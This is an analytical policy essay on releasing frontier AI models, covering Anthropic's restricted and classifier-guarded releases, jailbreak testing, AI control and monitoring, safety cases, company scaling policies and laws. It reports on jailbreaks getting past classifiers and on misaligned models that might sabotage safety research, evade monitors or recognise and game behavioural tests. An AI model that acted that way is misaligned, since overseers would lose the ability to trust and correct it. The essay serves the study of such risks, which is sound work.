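The company instead offered the model, for cybersecurity use only, to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations got access. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in video software,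 in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

In cybersecurity, this limit separated harmful uses from valuable ones well, because it gave defenders a head start and kept attackers out. But it was crude in other fields, since a chemist or an accountant could not use the model at all, even though their work had nothing to do with hacking.

Anthropic wanted to eventually release models of this class widely, and said this would require safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It did not make wider release depend on understanding the model better. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. It also said that neither Anthropic nor, as far as the company knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release.

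A week later Anthropic judged that its safeguards were ready. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the launch of Claude Fable 5, the first model of this class that anyone could use. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards removed. Anthropic protected Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model answers instead. In early data, the weaker model stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions.

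The published evidence for these safeguards was behavioural. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break them for rewards without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during brief testing. Anthropic thinks such tricks are probably impossible to rule out, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch people before they use them at scale. To help with this, it keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, which is a drawback for customers who value their privacy.

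A jailbreak technique soon tested the safeguards, prompting a US export control order that led Anthropic to withdraw both models in June. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reports that the order covered only foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, but the company blocked everyone to be sure of complying. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

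That figure is less reassuring if attackers can keep trying. If exactly 99% of attempts were blocked, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, so Anthropic also needs to notice the failed attempts. Amodei hoped to block jailbreaks systematically by looking inside the model, but that had not happened.

Access for security work continued to widen. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that Mythos 5 was available inside a product that scans code for flaws. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access for security teams that pass the company's checks, while its general models still blocked most cybersecurity work. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) kept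 the same arrangement, in which one model is open to everyone with safeguards and to approved organisations with fewer safeguards.

Over seven months, Anthropic replaced a restriction on the whole model with restrictions on particular requests and users. It justified the general release by citing better classifiers, and the wider access for security teams by citing its checks on those teams. Neither decision depended on new knowledge of how the model works, as one would expect when the main danger is misuse. The newer restrictions are better targeted, because they give the accountant nearly the full model and still keep most attackers away from its hacking skills. The chemist gains less, since Fable 5 passed most requests about chemistry and biology to the weaker model.

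Limiting which customers had access did not reduce risks inside Anthropic, which used Mythos Preview heavily for its own research, coding and security work. Anthropic left harm through outside use out of its risk assessment because so few outsiders had access, but it acknowledged that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the assessment covered, such as sabotaging safety research. The model could not manage access controls, but the company did not think restricted permissions alone ruled out any of these dangers. It relied on monitoring and on evidence about the model's alignment, including, to a small extent, inspections of earlier models' internals.

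### Whether to wait for understanding

The case for requiring understanding first is strongest when the possible damage is enormous. Suppose the damage in the invented example were 100,000 instead of 1,000. Even a limited release after two independent clean results would then have an expected harm of about 58, for a benefit of 12. For the benefit to equal the expected harm, the chance of a defect would have to fall to about 0.1% for a limited release and 0.02% for an unrestricted one. Today's tools cannot provide that much assurance, so release would have to wait for better ones. But nobody knows the right figure for the damage, and a developer who accepts this argument may have to wait indefinitely.

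Others put limits first because interpretability tools may not mature in time. AI control researchers look for permissions and monitoring that would keep people safe even if no inspection reveals that a model is misaligned. Engineers can test whether a sandbox contains a model without knowing the model's goals. This approach suits models that are useful and dangerous but not yet able to evade oversight.

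Deployment limits fail too, and more capable models are better at getting around them. Many limits also stop working once a developer publishes a model's parameters. Barez and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads such a model can remove the filters around it. For these models, what the parameters contain matters far more, because the developer has few other ways to prevent harm after release.

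Barez and colleagues also describe a "Complete Understanding" trap, in which some researchers want to understand a model fully before anyone deploys it. Critics reply that this may be impractical or even counterproductive, and that partial understanding with strong behavioural safeguards may be safe enough for general AI services. Waiting delays the benefits and reduces the feedback from real use that could guide safety research. Except in special cases such as high-stakes domains, Barez and colleagues would let developers release models that meet rigorous practical thresholds, keep studying them, and add interpretability tools as they become ready.

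They also worry that a company that spends heavily on interpretability may have less money for safety training or monitoring that could reduce risk sooner. Training one kind of transcoder on a model with 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips. They recommend estimating how much safety a large interpretability project would add compared with other uses of the same resources.

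Mythos Preview gives some support to the argument about feedback, since its worst incidents were discovered mostly when Anthropic's staff used it. But this kind of feedback requires exposure to the model's faults. That exposure is worth accepting when the faults are small and reversible, such as emailing the wrong colleague, but not when the first clear evidence of a fault could be a catastrophe. The exception for high-stakes domains is meant to cover such cases, but a general-purpose agent with hacking skills can create high stakes in any domain.

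Amodei proposes export controls on advanced chips as a way to gain time for interpretability research. The controls would slow China's AI companies, and he believes that, if well enforced, they could give the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years. These countries could then use part of that lead to improve interpretability before building truly powerful AI, and still stay in front. Without a lead, he expects geopolitical pressure to make any slowdown essentially impossible.

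This plan requires a company or country with a lead to know that it has one, and to give some of it up voluntarily when using it would be very profitable. Competitors inside the same country must hold back as well, and export controls on China do not make them do so. The lead may also be too short. Amodei's date for a dependable scan is at least three years after his date for powerful AI, so even two extra years would not close the gap. The extra time could still help, because he expects each advance in interpretability to reduce the danger somewhat, and progress might be faster than he predicted.

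The Mythos restriction was a small example of buying time. Fable 5 launched about nine weeks after the limited release was announced, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months of June. Anthropic used the time to build classifiers and help defenders, not to wait for interpretability to mature. It says in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) that some of its partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen reviewed eight systems in twelve days, work that the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

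Partners could not verify, disclose and patch flaws as fast as the model found them, and in October Anthropic (2026) wrote that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. An attacker with a similar model could still find and exploit the unpatched flaws. Interpretability researchers given more time could face the same problem if they produced thousands of findings about a model faster than anyone could check them or correct the model.

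### The costs of waiting and of haste

Limits can block beneficial research even when they work. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 helped its protein specialists speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that 9 of the 14 proteins in one study yielded strong drug candidates. Most outside biologists could not use these abilities at first, because the company chose a broad block so that it could release the model sooner. It planned to give access to a small number of vetted researchers.

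The developer had reason to be cautious. In one test, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. A classifier given only the request may not be able to distinguish these projects, so it is hard to avoid blocking some good research until the developer can check who is asking.

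Waiting also achieves less if other companies don't wait. A limit on one model prevents only the harm that people could not do just as easily with another. If a rival releases a similar model without safeguards, attackers will switch to it, while the cautious developer's honest customers remain restricted. This weakens the case for a long delay by one company alone, but not the case for a short delay that defenders use well or for limits that apply to every developer.

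Haste creates risks that are harder to foresee. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they created significant safety risks with that model, but it considered this standard of care inadequate for more capable ones. A developer in a hurry has less time to find such errors, and they may do more harm with the next model.

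People sometimes argue for caution because a delay can end at any time, while a catastrophe may be permanent. This argument is persuasive for the worst risks, where the harm could be vastly greater than the benefit. But delay can also cause permanent losses, such as the death of a patient whom a new drug would have saved, and the argument is quite weak for a tool that reads X-rays slightly better than a tired radiologist.

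A limited release reduces both drawbacks of waiting. In the original example, a developer that withholds the model while researchers improve their tools gives up the whole benefit of 20. If it offers the model under the limit, it gives up only 8. Limits therefore reduce the benefit lost while waiting for understanding, which is another way the two are complements. A limited release also produces some of the real-world evidence that a withheld model cannot, though that evidence is more informative about restricted use than about unrestricted use.

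### How an inspection can loosen limits too far

An inspection can do harm if people trust it too much. The developer in the earlier example believes its inspection detects 98% of defects, but it really detects 30%. After a clean result, the developer puts the chance of a defect at 0.1% instead of the true 3.9%. Because 0.1% is below the 0.9% threshold, the developer lifts the limit. It expects this policy to gain about 16 on average, but the policy loses about 17.

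Without any inspection, the same developer would have kept the limit and gained 7. The inspection left the developer about 24 worse off, even though it caught some defective models. If the developer had used the same weak inspection but kept the limit after a clean result, it would have gained 7.2, so almost all of the damage comes from lifting the limit.

Anthropic did not make this mistake with Mythos, since it did not loosen its restrictions because of a clean inspection. But confidence can also increase exposure gradually, without anyone formally deciding to remove a restriction. People who have seen a model behave well tend to give it longer tasks and check its work less often. If the chance of a defect halves while exposure triples, the expected harm goes up, even though each person may have acted reasonably on the evidence they had.

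A developer can make this less likely by deciding before an inspection which results would justify lifting which limits. It then has less freedom to read a mixed result as permission to launch. It should also use a pessimistic estimate of the tool's sensitivity in the calculation. In the example, a single inspection with a 10% false alarm rate would justify lifting the limit only if it detected at least 85% of defects. If trials on planted defects suggest a 90% detection rate, but accidental defects might be much harder to find, the developer should keep the limit and look for a second check that fails for different reasons.

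## What companies and governments require before release

Developers' published safety policies and the law both constrain their release decisions. A rule about AI can require an understanding of the model's internals, explanations of its decisions, test results, or disclosure of what the developer did and found. As of December 2026, the leading companies' policies and the main EU and US rules mostly require tests and disclosure, and some laws require explanations. None of them requires a model to pass an inspection of its internals before release.

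### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current in December. Interpretability has a small part in it. Once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic plans, among other things, to assess its models' alignment systematically, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability".

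The policy separates these plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. At the same threshold, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own. The argument could draw on restrictions, monitoring and evidence that the models do not tend to deceive people. Inspecting a model might provide some of that evidence, but a developer could also rely on behavioural tests. However, the policy warns that models this capable might manipulate the evidence, which is a reason to want more than behavioural tests.

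In April 2025, Amodei thought formal interpretability scans of models' internals would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tested and deployed its most capable models, such as those at "AI Safety Level 4". Anthropic's current policy no longer lists the controls that future safety levels would need, because the company found such lists too rigid.

The consequences of missing a goal have also become less severe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections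 would set the pace. Anthropic now calls its plans public goals and promises to report when it misses them.

Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay a model in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and clearly no competitor is about to catch up. In the second, every competitor at that level can make a strong safety argument, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

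Amodei's company has voluntarily delayed a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's November essay, in which he says the company put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The company must get an outside review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold it to its mission, requests one. It must also get one if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic said in a November securities filing that it had met that threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

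### Reviews before internal use and release

Some people use a new model before customers do, so a review just before public release can come too late. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review with Mythos Preview to address this, but the review did not prevent the incidents described earlier.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still included a review before internal deployment. If Anthropic decides that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already publicly analysed, the scaling policy also requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days. Anthropic can keep using the model internally during that time.

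OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a more complete sequence on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a review before the model moves between stages. During research, the model trains without live internet access, and a central system can stop its output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. During internal deployment, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely. For external deployment, the company adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale. A model that fails a review should stay at its current stage, but OpenAI runs the reviews itself.

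OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring developers to document in a structured way why it is safe to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run before they do so. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases like those for aircraft and nuclear power stations. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

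Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun letting outside evaluators in. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's decision in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so at least one assessor has the expertise to study a model's internals, but it is uncertain whether OpenAI will give it enough access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

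The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing it. It does the same for large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. For models that might deceive people, the company proposes automated monitoring of their written reasoning. It acknowledges that this will stop being enough once models can reason effectively in ways people cannot monitor, and that the methods for that stage still need research. Interpretability is an obvious candidate, but the framework does not require it.

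### How a safety case could use internal evidence

A safety case begins with a claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can see which evidence the conclusion depends on.

In its August risk report, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the details of how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. Evidence from the models' internals fits most naturally in the assessment. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. The overall argument therefore depends heavily on the misalignment being absent, and better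 inspections would help most in establishing that.

An invented safety case for a coding agent shows how a reviewer might use such evidence:

- **Main claim:** the chance that the agent seriously sabotages the company's work this year is below 0.2%.
- **The agent is probably not misaligned.** Experience with similar models suggests a 5% chance that it is. An inspection that detects 70% of defects and raises false alarms on 10% of sound models found nothing, which lowers the chance to about 1.7%.
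- **Safeguards would stop most sabotage.** In trials, the sandbox and a human reviewer stopped 90% of attempts.

The chance of successful sabotage is at most 1.7% × 10% = 0.17%, so the claim just holds. Without the inspection, the chance would be 5% × 10% = 0.5%, and the claim would fail. The inspection must detect at least about 65% of defects for the claim to hold. If the developer estimated the 70% detection rate from only 100 planted defects, the true rate could easily be as low as 60%, and a careful reviewer should reject the case.

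The developer could then improve the inspection or tighten the safeguards. If the safeguards stopped more than 96% of attempts, the claim would hold without any internal evidence. The developer could also use probes to monitor the agent at work. But if the inspection relied on the same probes, they might miss a misaligned agent both times, and multiplying the two figures would understate the risk.

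### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places the strictest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, override it and stop it. The Act does not require anyone to understand how a neural network works internally.

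Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to describe any circuits or features inside the model. A bank could tell a rejected applicant that a scoring system rated the application poorly, that a loan officer relied on the score, and that high existing debt was the main reason.

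The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and EU legislators agreed to it in 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before that date. Developers must document how they built and tested a model. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, and must also reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

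Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. When the Commission evaluates a model, Article 92 lets it request access through technical means, including source code. It could perhaps use this power to study the model's internals, but a developer can comply with the Act without having studied them.

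### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to explain credit denials since long before language models existed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a rejected applicant to the specific principal reasons, and a lender cannot meet this requirement by saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

The official commentary on Regulation B describes one way to find the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified. In this invented example, the applicant lost the most ground on payment history and length of credit history:

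| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just qualified | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment history | 40 | 55 | −15 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 22 | −12 |
| Existing debt | 30 | 35 | −5 |
| Income | 25 | 24 | +1 |

The lender would give those two factors as its reasons. According to the commentary, it does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. But the reasons must be factors the lender actually used, and these are hard to identify with a neural network because it does not give each factor its own points. The lender has to estimate each factor's influence, and different methods can give different results.

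The rules therefore do not ban neural networks outright, but a lender that cannot reliably identify its reasons for refusing credit cannot comply. Applicants can sue for their losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 each, and regulators can also act. Better interpretability could help lenders comply, but a lender could know the reasons for every refusal and still not know whether the model would behave well in a recession.

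### California's SB 53

California's approach relies mostly on disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts, set out principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'" without endorsing any bill. The legislature then passed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

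These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and any outside evaluators' role. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if it puts lives in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation, but SB 53 does not let the state block a release.

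Companies must follow their own frameworks, so a promise to inspect a model's internals could become legally binding if a company included it in its framework. The same promise in Anthropic's scaling policy would not necessarily be binding, because Anthropic addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposals, notes that California and New York already require safety frameworks and system cards. It argues that federal law should also require regular risk reports and independent evaluation.

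### The June 2026 executive order and the withdrawal of two models

The federal government had no general power to approve AI models, and the executive order of June 2026 did not create one. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, the order called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

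That same month, the government showed that it could remove models anyway. On 12 June, the Commerce Department forced the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The withdrawal lasted until 1 July. The visible remedy was a better external safeguard, the new classifier on Fable 5. The government later asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. The Lawfare analysis concluded that the United States had a licensing system in practice.

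If so, nobody outside the government could tell what a model must do to pass. ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to disclose information about the framework. Developers who have not seen the standard cannot prepare evidence to meet it, and interpretability researchers cannot tell whether better tools would have changed the decisions.

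The table compares these rules. "Explanations" means explanations of individual decisions.

| Rule | Understanding of internals | Explanations | Test results | Disclosure | If the demand is not met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Planned, but not a condition of release | No | Yes | Yes | Anthropic reports missed goals; it promises delay in only two situations |
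| Anthropic's review before internal use | No published requirement | No | Yes | Partly, in risk reports | Anthropic decides |
| OpenAI's staged reviews | No published requirement | No | Yes | Partly | The model should not move to the next stage |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No | No | Yes | Partly | The company should hold the model back until it accepts the safety case |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fines; authorities can order withdrawal |
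| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | No, but the Commission can request technical access | No | Yes | Yes, partly to regulators only | Fines; the Commission can restrict or recall the model |
| US credit rules | No | Yes | No | To the applicant | Lawsuits and action by regulators |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the company's framework promises it | No | Yes, in summary | Yes | Fines, but no power to block a release |
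| US executive order | No | No | Voluntary access for government testing | No public requirement | No formal penalty, but the government has used export controls to force a withdrawal |

### How Amodei's position changed

In April 2025, Amodei opposed compulsory scans because it was unclear what a law should require companies to do. He preferred disclosure, which would let companies learn from each other and show outsiders which companies behaved more responsibly.

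By June 2026, Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that it had been the right policy while the risks were uncertain, since legislators might otherwise have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. Mythos Preview convinced him that the risks had arrived. He now wanted the government to regulate AI somewhat as it regulates aircraft, with mandatory testing by qualified third parties and the power to block or reverse releases. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

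He did not ask for compulsory interpretability tests. The essay changed his view of who should judge a model and what they should be able to do about it, but left open what evidence they should use. His earlier objection to requiring scans could therefore still stand.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An independent evaluator would have access to the company's unredacted risk report and most capable models, and could question staff. The evaluator would then publish its own view of the risks. The framework doesn't say whether access to a model includes its activations, which an evaluator would need in order to repeat the company's interpretability work.

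The framework offers legislators several ways to stop a dangerous release. A government agency could act if the company has not published the required reports, if the evaluator is unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the assessment finds a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency might impose fines, forbid further releases until the company fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, a law could require the agency to go to court first but allow temporary measures when a catastrophe is imminent.

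In September, Amodei went further and called for slower AI development. He also conceded a basic weakness in Anthropic's long reports, quoted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". That is a good argument for evaluators who work inside the company. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, made such evaluators one of five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and controls on the pace of frontier development. Interpretability is not one of the five, but he wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on how well people can look inside it.

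Anthropic adopted a small version of the speed limit as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. Two weeks is enough for some tests and a few investigations, but with current tools it is far too short to understand a new model in depth.

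Another criticism concerns who is making these proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should police itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a reason for someone else to set the standards and choose the evaluators, though it doesn't make Amodei's proposals wrong.

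### Anthropic's October bill

Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

The bill was also weaker than parts of what Anthropic had proposed in June:

| Question | June 2026 proposals | October 2026 bill |
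| --- | --- | --- |
| Do evaluators need a licence? | Government should explore licensing | No |
| When can the government stop a model? | Several options, including action after an assessment finds a significant risk of catastrophe | Only after showing a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| What happens to state laws? | Federal law should override them only if it is at least as strong as Anthropic's strongest proposals, and then narrowly | The bill would override some of them |

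Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The bill's supporters could fairly say that the June framework already listed court approval as an option. Courts also protect companies from a government that blocks models for political reasons, which is a concern when federal officials have not published their criteria.

But having to prove an *imminent* risk would make the power hard to use against misalignment. An inspection might reveal a hidden aim without showing when, or even whether, the model would act on it, so an agency with strong evidence of the aim could still lose in court.

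The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a separate proposal for compulsory evaluation before release by CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Inspecting a model's internals would take longer than running standard tests, so CAISI would be especially likely to skip it under a tight deadline.

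### Whether to write interpretability into law now

Supporters of a legal requirement can point out that developers face strong pressure to spend their money elsewhere, because interpretability is expensive and much of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people who are not their customers. A requirement would also create demand for better tools and could give outsiders access that companies may not grant voluntarily. A law that relied entirely on behavioural tests might become less useful as models get better at recognising the tests.

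The main objection to requiring interpretability by law is that legislators don't know what result to require. A rule that a model must contain no deceptive features would depend on the labels researchers give to features, which they know can mislead. Requiring that an approved tool find nothing would reward weak tools, since nobody knows how many accidental defects any of them detects. It would also encourage companies to train their models until the tool stopped raising alarms, even if the underlying problem remained.

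Companies might also look for a lenient inspector, a danger that Anthropic's framework calls "evaluator shopping". Suppose each inspector misses 30% of defective models, and their errors are independent. A company that privately hired three inspectors and submitted only the best report would get a clean result for a defective model with probability

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657.

A requirement that appears to stop 70% of defective models would then stop only about 34%. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to companies at random. A law could also require companies to disclose every inspection they commission.

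Amodei says that when Anthropic gave itself fixed lists of safety requirements, some of the biggest risks were not on them. He also warns that requirements of little value can take up 95% of the compliance effort. A company can rewrite its own policy within months, but a law is much harder to change. If Congress had required sparse autoencoders in 2024, companies might still be producing feature dictionaries for regulators after researchers had found that simple probes did better on some practical tasks.

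These objections are strong against a pass mark, but much weaker against disclosure and access. A law could require developers to report which internal tools they used, what parts of the model they examined, and how often the tools found planted defects or raised false alarms. It could also entitle independent evaluators to study activations under strict security. The main drawback would be a greater risk that someone steals a model or its secrets. Developers could reduce that risk by having the evaluators work on the developers' premises.

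Legislators could specify now what evidence would justify a pass mark, and leave the mark itself to later regulations. For example, they might require blind trials on models as capable as those awaiting release. Auditors would have to find defects that an independent team had planted, and correctly clear the models that have no defects.
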